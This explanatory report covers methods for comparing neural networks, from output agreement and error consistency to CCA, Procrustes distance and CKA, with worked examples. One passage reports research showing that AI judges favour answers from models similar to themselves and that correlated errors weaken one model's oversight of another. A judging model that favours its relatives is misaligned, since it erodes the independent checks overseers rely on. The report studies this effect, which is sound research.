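# Behavioural and geometric similarity between neural networks

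## Two ways to compare neural networks

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers that control those steps, called weights, until the outputs are good. Two networks with the same design and the same training data almost never finish with the same weights, because training begins from random values and usually draws its examples in a random order. Comparing weights number by number is therefore of little use, so researchers compare either the outputs the networks produce or the patterns of numbers that form inside the networks as they produce them. These two approaches can give different results for the same pair of networks, and much of the research concerns how far one can substitute for the other.

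### Inside a small image classifier

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026), for example, trains a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. The network processes each picture in stages, called layers. The first layer slides 32 small filters, each three pixels by three, across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each spot. The second layer does the same to the first layer's results with 64 filters. After each of these two layers, the network keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid of numbers for each of the 64 filters. A third layer reduces these grids to 128 numbers, and an output layer turns the 128 numbers into ten scores, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

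Each of the 128 positions in the third layer is a unit (many papers say "neuron"), and the number it holds for a given picture is its activation. The unit computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and replacing a negative result with zero, a rule called ReLU.

We can feed the network 2,000 test pictures, 200 of each digit, as Mutlu does, and record the layer's 128 activations for each picture as one row of a table. This table, with 2,000 rows and 128 columns, is the activation matrix. Each row is the layer's encoding of one picture, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the pictures. The whole set of activations is the layer's representation of the pictures. It depends on both the layer and the pictures, so a different batch of pictures gives a different matrix.

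The readout is everything after the layer under study, and it turns that layer's representation into an output. For the first layer the readout is most of the network, but for the third it is only the output layer, which computes ten weighted sums of 128 numbers.

### Rotations, stretches and invariance

A row of 128 numbers is a point in 128-dimensional space, which nobody can draw. Two units give a point we can draw, with the first unit's activation as the horizontal position and the second's as the vertical position. Suppose a two-unit layer places three pictures, two sevens and a one, at the points in the top line of this table. The other lines give the points for the same pictures after three kinds of change.

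| | First seven | Second seven | One | Distance between the sevens | Distance from first seven to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) | 2 | 3 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−4, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Everything doubled | (2, 2) | (6, 2) | (2, 8) | 4 | 6 |
| First unit multiplied by 4 | (4, 1) | (12, 1) | (4, 4) | 8 | 3 |

The quarter turn moves all three points but, like any rotation, keeps the distances between them the same. Uniform scaling changes the distances but keeps their proportions. The stretch in the last line changes the proportions enough that the first seven, which was closer to the other seven, is now closer to the one.

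All three are linear maps, meaning that each new activation is a weighted sum of the old ones. They are also invertible, since another linear map can undo them. A linear map that sets the second unit to zero is not invertible. It would move the first seven and the one to the same point, (1, 0), and no readout could then tell them apart. If *R* is the activation matrix, an invertible linear map replaces it with *RA*, where *A* is any square matrix that has an inverse. For uniform scaling, *A* multiplies everything by one positive number. For rotations and reflections, *A* is orthogonal (its transpose is its inverse). Reordering the units also corresponds to an orthogonal *A*.

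That last operation shows why anyone comparing two networks has to consider such maps. The numbering of units is arbitrary. If unit 5 in one network does the job of unit 90 in another, hardly anyone would count that as a real difference, so a sensible measure should give the same score whatever the order of the columns. A change that leaves a measure's score unchanged is called an invariance of that measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, lists six families of change that researchers commonly treat as invariances: reorderings of units, orthogonal maps, uniform scaling, invertible linear maps, translations (adding the same constants to every row), and affine maps, which combine an invertible linear map with a translation.

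Researchers disagree about how much to disregard when comparing representations. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued for disregarding every invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could undo it and leave the network's overall behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues objected that this goes too far when a layer has more units than there are inputs. For example, if a layer of ten units represents three pictures as linearly independent points, some invertible linear map carries them onto any other three independent points, so nearly every pair of representations would count as identical. Kornblith and colleagues added that invertible linear maps affect training, and preferred to disregard only orthogonal maps, such as rotations. But some word representations have axes with fixed meanings, such as one running from "dark" to "bright", and rotating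 these representations would destroy what makes them useful.

### Acting alike and arranging inputs alike

Two networks are behaviourally similar if they give the same outputs or do equally well at a task. They are geometrically similar if they arrange the same inputs alike, putting the same pictures close together and the same pictures far apart. Klabunde and colleagues divide the field this way, but call the two kinds of similarity "functional" and "representational". Others, such as Balogh and Jelasity (2024) in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, call the second kind "structural". This report uses "behavioural" and "geometric" because they describe more directly what is being compared.

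The survey defines 53 measures. Klabunde and colleagues sort the behavioural ones by how much detail they use. The least detailed compare overall performance, such as accuracy. Others compare the labels the networks choose for each input, or the probabilities behind those labels. A further group uses gradients, which record how the output responds to small changes in the input, or tests whether an input altered to fool one network also fools the other. The last method, stitching, joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer. Stitching uses internal activations, but it counts as behavioural because it tests whether the joined network still performs its task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, a 2021 paper that helped to establish the method, frames the question as whether network B can achieve its task using network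 A's representations.

The same survey divides geometric measures into six groups. One group looks for pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the inputs vary together. A second maps one representation onto the other as closely as the permitted maps allow, then measures the remaining gap. A third computes how similar each input is to every other input within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score from 0 to 1, belongs to this group. The other three compare, respectively, each input's nearest neighbours, the overall shape of the cloud of points (its holes and connected pieces), and summary statistics such as how spread out the points are.

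Invariance is a problem for geometric measures but hardly for behavioural ones, because each output column has a fixed meaning. In every copy of a digit classifier, for example, the third score is the score for "2". A measure that ignored column order would rate two classifiers as identical even if one predicted "2" with complete confidence wherever the other predicted "7".

Each approach also has a weakness. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a purely geometric score gives little information about whether one representation could replace the other in practice. In their stitching experiments, they also found that purely behavioural scores could be high for layers that plainly do different work.

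### Why the answers can come apart

In the example of the two sevens and the one, suppose the readout adds the first activation to twice the second. The original points then give outputs of 3, 5 and 9. If we multiply the first unit's activation by 4, as in the last line of the table, and the readout divides it by 4 before adding, the outputs are still 3, 5 and 9. The later layer has undone the change in the earlier one, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone that the distances between pictures had changed. In networks with ReLU units, a later layer can exactly undo this kind of rescaling as long as the multiplier is positive.

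Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the general version in networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU step, where the output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible *Q*, transforms the hidden activations by *Q* but leaves the output unchanged. They also took a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST and adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 pictures together formed an image of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training picture fixed. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an image, so the experiment shows which activations are possible but not which ones training tends to find.

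Networks can also have identical geometry but behave differently. For example, two networks could share the three original points but have different readouts. One readout outputs "yes" when the first activation is above 2, which is true only for the second seven. The other outputs "yes" when the second activation is above 2, which is true only for the one. The two networks therefore disagree on two of the three pictures.

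Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the disagreement. However, networks that give similar outputs don't necessarily have similar representations. Their agreement can also result from the choice of test inputs, since almost any competent network gives the same answer on easy inputs, while unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

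### What researchers want from a comparison

Much of the interest in comparing networks comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps by which a network produces its output. This work studies particular networks, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a finding to others. If researchers identify a mechanism in GPT-2, an early language model, which other models have it too? *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that if networks resemble each other only loosely, even a complete account of one may not apply to another.

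Trott's own test used Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. Each size has nine training runs with different random seeds (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Trott looked at a simple component that directs attention from each token, a word or piece of a word, to the previous one. Across seeds and sizes, this component emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but its position in the network varied considerably more. Whether the finding "carries over" therefore depends partly on which aspect of it has to match.

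Geometry can also determine whether a tool built for one network works on another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. A dictionary fitted to one seed of Pythia-70m did worse on another seed's activations than guessing their average. After McCann used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two seeds, the same dictionary worked almost as well as it had on its original network. The two representations would therefore count as nearly the same under a measure that ignores rotations, even though the dictionary was useless on the second network until the rotation was known.

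*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares image autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it, trained from five random seeds per design. It found no single invariance, rotation included, that could account for the differences between seeds. This is compatible with the earlier rotation result, since the two studies concern different networks and tasks, but together they suggest that it is risky to choose one invariance in advance.

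A retrained network may find the old solution again or a different one that scores as well. Mutlu examined this with 20 pairs of digit classifiers. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then had the same further training on all ten. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The geometry still differed, with one minus the average CKA over two layers at 0.139, where 0 would mean perfect agreement. The matched networks also gave different answers on about 3% of pictures, so "the same behaviour" here means the same accuracy, not the same output on every input. The networks are small and the task is easy, and it is hard to say whether 0.139 is a large difference.

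Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give a more practical reason to care. They trained 278 small language models, identical except for the seed, on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. All the models ended within a 5% band of training loss, the error score that training is meant to lower. Yang and Park then trained each model further to calculate angles between lines that join cities. Every test example mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, which none of the examples in this further training did. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the models.

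To test whether the representations were responsible, they trained two of the poor models to copy a good model's activations at one layer, and kept this objective while training them on the new task. Test accuracy rose to 0.28 in one and 0.27 in the other. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. Two networks that behave alike now may therefore diverge with further training, and comparing their current outputs would do little to predict it.

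Neuroscientists also use these methods to compare deep networks with the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes deep networks as candidate models of the ventral pathway, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. A researcher can show the same images to an animal and a network, record from both, and compare the two activation matrices, one with a column per neuron and the other with a column per unit. Studies have found conflicting evidence for the attractive hypothesis that networks which are better at vision tasks also resemble the brain more closely.

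The measures themselves may be part of the problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports the criticism that the standard measures are too flexible to separate good models of the brain from poor ones. Braun and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations where they knew exactly what each network computed. They tested how well a linear formula could predict one network's activations from another's, a common way of scoring models against brains. The score depended mainly on whether the networks' representations also carried information irrelevant to the task, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. A model that predicts neural recordings well may therefore still compute something different from the brain.

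## Comparing what networks output

A researcher can compare two networks by their outputs using only a shared set of test inputs and each network's answers. The method therefore works on commercial models with private weights, and on people.

### Accuracy and agreement

The coarsest measure is the difference in performance, |*q*₁ − *q*₂|, where *q* is usually accuracy. For two digit classifiers that each label 90% of pictures correctly, the difference is 0. But they could be making their mistakes on entirely different pictures, so researchers often compare the labels directly:

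disagreement rate = (inputs that get different labels) / (all inputs)

The agreement rate is 1 minus the disagreement rate. Accuracy limits how far two networks can disagree. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the disagreement rate cannot fall below |*e*₁ − *e*₂| or rise above *e*₁ + *e*₂. Two classifiers at 90% accuracy can disagree on 0 to 20% of inputs, but two at 99% can disagree on 2% at most. Mutlu's matched pairs of digit classifiers gave different answers on about 3% of pictures, but their accuracy of at least 97% already limited disagreement to 6%, so the low rate does not show that they are nearly identical.

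### Correcting for chance

To separate agreement from accuracy, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency. It tests whether two systems make mistakes on the same inputs more often than chance would produce, and uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If systems with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ made their errors independently, we would expect

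chance overlap = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between human raters:

κ = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

A κ of 1 means the two systems are always right or wrong together, 0 means this happens as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means it happens less often than that.

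Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate. By chance, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, an overlap of 82%. If the observed overlap is 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The step from 82% to 90% may seem small, but for 1,000 pictures it means five times as many shared errors:

| | Both right | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Both wrong |
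|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Observed | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that makes κ easier to interpret. If the second classifier copies the first one's response with some fixed probability, and otherwise responds independently with the same accuracy, then κ equals the probability of copying. Our two classifiers therefore overlap as much as if one had copied 44% of its responses from the other.

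This interpretation assumes the two systems are equally accurate. If their accuracies are 90% and 60%, the observed overlap can't exceed 70%, because the first system is right and the second wrong on at least 30% of all items. The chance overlap is 58%, so κ can't exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. If exactly one system makes no errors, κ is 0. If both make no errors, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

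κ is also noisy. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 test items. They then added confidence intervals to the published results of two influential benchmarks. The gap between people and networks held up, but many of the differences between one vision network and another were not statistically significant.

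Geirhos and colleagues first found that gap when they compared people with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One test used 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, which its designers had called the best current model of the primate visual pathway. Although CORnet-S was built to resemble a brain, it made much the same mistakes as ResNet-50, with a κ of 0.711 between the two networks.

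### Logits and probabilities

Error consistency treats two different mistakes as agreement. If one classifier takes a 3 for an 8 and another takes it for a 5, both are wrong, and the picture adds to their overlap. The measure also leaves out confidence. Finer measures use the scores behind the label, which are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns a network's logits *z* into probabilities:

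*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*k*))

Here *c* is one label and the sum runs over all labels *k*. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can have different logits but identical probabilities.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same labels,

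KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) log [*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)]

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose one network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of being a seven and 0.1 of being a one, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose "seven", but the KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. In the other direction it is about 0.31. The divergence from the first to the second is infinite if the second network gives zero probability to a label that has some probability under the first. Klabunde and colleagues describe a common alternative for comparing two networks, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint of the two. It is symmetric and always finite. With either measure, the score for a pair of networks is the average over the test inputs.

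These divergences don't correct for accuracy. Two very accurate, confident networks put nearly all their probability on the correct label, so the divergence between them is small whether or not they share their few mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure for multiple-choice questions that combines probabilities with a chance correction. CAPA has the same form as κ but redefines both terms.

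Observed agreement is now the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question this is Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*), summed over the options *o*, and CAPA uses the average over all questions. For chance agreement, Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that give the correct option the same probability on every question, equal to the real models' averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has *k* options,

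chance agreement = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) / (*k* − 1)

Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. If we compare only their top answers, the models disagree completely, although their probabilities barely differ. In CAPA, their observed agreement is about 0.5. A drawback of CAPA is that two identical models score below 1 if they are unsure. If both give each option a probability of 0.5, answers sampled from them would match only half the time, even though their KL divergence is zero.

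### Shared mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on a larger scale. Among the questions that two models both answered wrongly, they calculated the share on which both chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 0.60, compared with one third for random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 0.423, compared with 0.127 for random choice.

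When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also chose the same wrong option more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

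Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers.

Similarity between models' outputs matters when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, scores rose with similarity to the judge, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after correcting for accuracy. When a larger model learned from a smaller model's labels, it gained more on tasks where the two had initially been less alike.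 These results are correlational, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

Whether the models are unusually alike depends on how alike we would expect unrelated models to be. The chance formula for κ assumes that a classifier is equally likely to fail on every item. Suppose instead that 800 of our 1,000 pictures are clear and the other 200 are blurred. Both classifiers always get the clear ones right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each blurred one right. Each classifier is then 90% accurate, on average both are wrong on 50 pictures, and κ is 0.44, as before, although the classifiers have nothing in common except that the same pictures are hard for both.

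Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this affects the earlier findings. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option of each question. Then they checked whether the models' errors were still correlated after accounting for these estimates. Allowing for difficulty substantially shrank the correlations and turned some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

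This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If all the models in a group miss a question, the method rates it as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to be alike, the correlations between them fell to little more than noise. The correlations grew again as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the Hugging Face data, however, a more flexible version of their method revealed two clusters of models that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues took this as evidence of some real common behaviour.

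Whether to correct for difficulty depends on the purpose of the comparison. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether people and networks find the same pictures hard, so correcting for difficulty would remove part of what they wanted to measure. If one model is meant to catch another's mistakes, a shared error is a problem whatever its cause.

More recent models still share wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how popular each question's wrong options were. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted, with an average corrected score of about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, the baseline predicts how often two models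 fail together from their overall error rates, so some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

Tieman and Markou also compared free-form text. They measured how much more two models' responses shrink when compressed together instead of separately, and removed the part of this difference that depends only on which characters the responses contain. Pairs whose text had less of the remaining structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on the benchmarks. The corrected score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Similarity in meaning showed almost no such trend.

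Raw correlations between errors can be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because the same outcome enters both errors, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no knowledge. The models' training data may also have contained the answers to some of the questions.

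### Linear probes and downstream accuracy

Researchers can also compare how useful two representations are for a new task. They freeze each network's weights, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them to predict a label such as whether a digit is even. The probe computes logits *rW* + *b* from a row of activations *r*, and training adjusts only *W* and *b*. In a common variation, researchers replace the readout with a new one, called a head, and train only that, whereas stitching uses another network's existing readout. For both the probe and the new head, the score is downstream accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs held back from training, and the comparison is again |*q*₁ − *q*₂|. Held-out inputs are essential because a probe on a layer with more units than training examples can usually fit any labels.

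If two probes score equally well, a linear formula can extract the label about equally well from both representations, but neither network necessarily uses that information. In the earlier example of two networks with identical points but different readouts, any probe would score the same on both, yet the networks disagree on two of the three pictures.

Two probes with the same accuracy may also fail on different inputs. If both are 90% accurate, they can disagree on up to 20% of items, so κ is worth computing for their answers too. Probe accuracy also provides little information about distances, because a probe can undo an invertible linear map just as a later layer can. In practice it may do so imperfectly, because many training methods penalise large weights, which makes heavily shrunken directions harder to use.

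### What the test inputs leave open

All these scores are averages over the chosen test inputs, and choosing different inputs can change them. In the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people and networks both labelled about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Testing more photographs would not have revealed this difference. If two networks agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.1% of such photographs, but this puts no limit on how often they disagree on silhouettes.

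Two systems could give the same output for every possible input and still reach their answers in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Networks with nearly the same outputs can likewise have different representations, which researchers can detect only by comparing the networks' activations.

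## Measuring the geometry of activations

Every geometric measure starts from two activation matrices, *X* and *Y*, for the same *n* inputs in the same order. The matrices can come from two networks or from two layers of one network, and most measures allow them to have different numbers of columns. Many measures first centre the columns by subtracting each unit's average activation from all its entries, so adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change the result. Each measure produces a single number, either a similarity (higher means more alike) or a distance (lower means more alike).

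### Four inputs and two units

A layer with two units is enough to show how the measures differ. Column *H* below gives its activations for four inputs. Each input's label is the sign of the second unit's activation.

| Input | Label | *H* (original) | *S* (stretched) | *D* (second unit deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 10 |
| 2 | − | (1, −1) | (10, −1) | 10 |
| 3 | + | (−1, 1) | (−10, 1) | −10 |
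| 4 | − | (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) | −10 |

We multiply the first unit by 10 to get *S*. If the readout divides that unit by 10 before using it, every output stays the same. We then delete the second unit from *S* to get *D*. Inputs 1 and 2 now have the same activation but opposite labels, and so do inputs 3 and 4, so no readout can get more than two of the four labels right. Someone who cares only about behaviour would want a measure to rate *H* and *S* as the same, and *S* and *D* as very different. The columns already average zero, so they need no centring.

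### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns that two representations share. A weighted sum of the units in *X* gives one number per input, which we can write as *Xw*, where *w* lists the weights. A weighted sum of the units in *Y* gives another such column, *Yv*. CCA chooses both sets of weights to make the two columns as strongly correlated as possible:

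ρ₁ = max corr(*Xw*, *Yv*)

It then looks for a second pair of columns with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, but requires each new column to be uncorrelated with the earlier one from the same representation. This continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller layer has units, *p*. The usual score is the average,

CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / *p*

and some researchers average the squares instead. Either score runs from 0 to 1.

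In practice, software computes all the correlations at once, and Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the derivation. The first step is to whiten each matrix, which means applying a linear map that makes the columns uncorrelated and gives every direction the same variance. If *X*′ and *Y*′ are the whitened matrices, scaled so that each column has length 1, the canonical correlations are the singular values of *X*′ᵀ*Y*′. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. For a matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, they are just the diagonal numbers.)

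Whitening removes every stretch, so no invertible linear map can change a CCA score. In the example, *H* and *S* become identical after whitening. Both correlations are 1, so the CCA score is 1, as we wanted.

However, CCA is also 1 for *S* and *D*. *D* has only one unit, so CCA finds only one pair of columns, and they match perfectly. The score shows that *S* contains everything in *D*, but not that *D* lacks something in *S*. If we instead keep two units but replace the second unit's activations with an irrelevant pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1), the correlations are 1 and 0, and their average falls to 0.5.

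### Two ways to discount noise

A plain average weights every direction equally, including those in which the activations barely vary. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued that many of these directions are mostly noise. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and looked at a layer of 512 units. The network was nearly as accurate with only the 25 most useful directions in that layer as with all 512.

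Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore discards minor directions before applying CCA. It first finds each representation's principal components. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. SVCCA keeps just enough of the leading components to account for a fixed share of the total variance, usually 99%.

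That cut-off can remove important information. In *S*, the squared activations add up to 400 for the first unit and 4 for the second, so the first accounts for 400/404, or 99.01%, of the variance. SVCCA therefore discards the second unit, the only one that carries the label. Had we multiplied the first unit by 9 instead of 10, its share would have been 98.8% and SVCCA would have kept both. After the cut, SVCCA gives a score of 1 even when we compare *S* with the version whose second unit is irrelevant.

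Morcos and colleagues preferred to give minor directions less weight without removing them. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They took the unsettled directions to be noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a weighted average:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|

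Here *h*ᵢ is the *i*th column that CCA found in *X*, scaled to length 1, and *x*ⱼ is the column of activations for unit *j*. The angle brackets mean multiplying two columns entry by entry and summing the results. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the units' activations. In *S* the weights are 20 and 2. For the version with the irrelevant second unit, PWCCA is (20 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 22, or 0.91, compared with 0.5 for the plain average.

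Morcos and colleagues tested both measures on artificial data with a known amount of shared structure. As they added noise, the plain average increasingly underestimated that amount, while PWCCA stayed fairly stable. But PWCCA's weights come from only one of the two representations, so comparing *X* with *Y* can give a different score from comparing *Y* with *X*.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after we turn one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

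*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*XQ* − *Y*‖

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections *Q*, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an exact formula, so nobody has to try out rotations:

*d*² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*)

For *H* and *S*, the first two terms are 8 and 404. The matrix *H*ᵀ*S* has 40 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values add up to 44. This gives *d*² = 8 + 404 − 88 = 324 and *d* = 18. No rotation improves the fit, so the distance comes entirely from each of the four points moving by 9, and √(4 × 9²) = 18.

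If the layers have different widths, we can add columns of zeros to the narrower one, as *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) describes. With a zero column in place of the deleted unit, the distance between *S* and *D* is only 2, because each point has moved by 1.

These distances grow if we scale up the activations, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) therefore divides each centred matrix by its norm ‖·‖ before comparing the matrices, and reports *d*², which then lies between 0 and 2. The harmless stretch that turns *H* into *S* gives a *d*² of 0.45, while the deletion that turns *S* into *D* and destroys the label gives only 0.01.

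Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, favour Procrustes distance because it also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Clustering many networks relies on this, because otherwise two networks could both be close to a third but far from each other. The usual scores from CCA, CKA and RSA can violate the inequality, although Williams and colleagues show that taking the arccosine of the average canonical correlation gives a CCA distance that satisfies it. They also describe a stricter version of Procrustes distance in which *Q* can only reorder the units, so each unit must match a single unit in the other network.

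### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the relations between inputs, which avoids having to match up the units at all. For each representation, linear CKA first builds a table with a row and a column for every input:

*K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ

Entry (*i*, *j*) of *K* is the dot product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*: multiply the two rows unit by unit and add up the results. It is large and positive if both inputs lie far from the centre in the same direction, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. CKA then measures how nearly proportional the two tables are:

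CKA = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *L*(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)²)

The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. An equivalent formula, ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖), is quicker to compute when there are more inputs than units.

For the four-input example, each table has 16 entries. They fall into four kinds of pair, with four entries of each kind:

| Pair of inputs | Dot product in *H* | in *S* | in *D* |
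|---|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 2 | 101 | 100 |
| Same first unit, opposite labels (1 and 2, 3 and 4) | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Opposite first unit, same label (1 and 3, 2 and 4) | 0 | −99 | −100 |
| Both opposite (1 and 4, 2 and 3) | −2 | −101 | −100 |

For *H* and *S*, the products of matching entries add up to 4 × (2 × 101 + 0 + 0 + 2 × 101) = 1,616. The squares add up to 32 for *H* and 160,016 for *S*, so

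CKA(*H*, *S*) = 1,616 / √(32 × 160,016) ≈ 0.71

For *S* and *D*, the products add up to 4 × (10,100 + 9,900 + 9,900 + 10,100) = 160,000, and the squares for *D* also add up to 160,000:

CKA(*S*, *D*) = 160,000 / √(160,016 × 160,000) ≈ 0.99995

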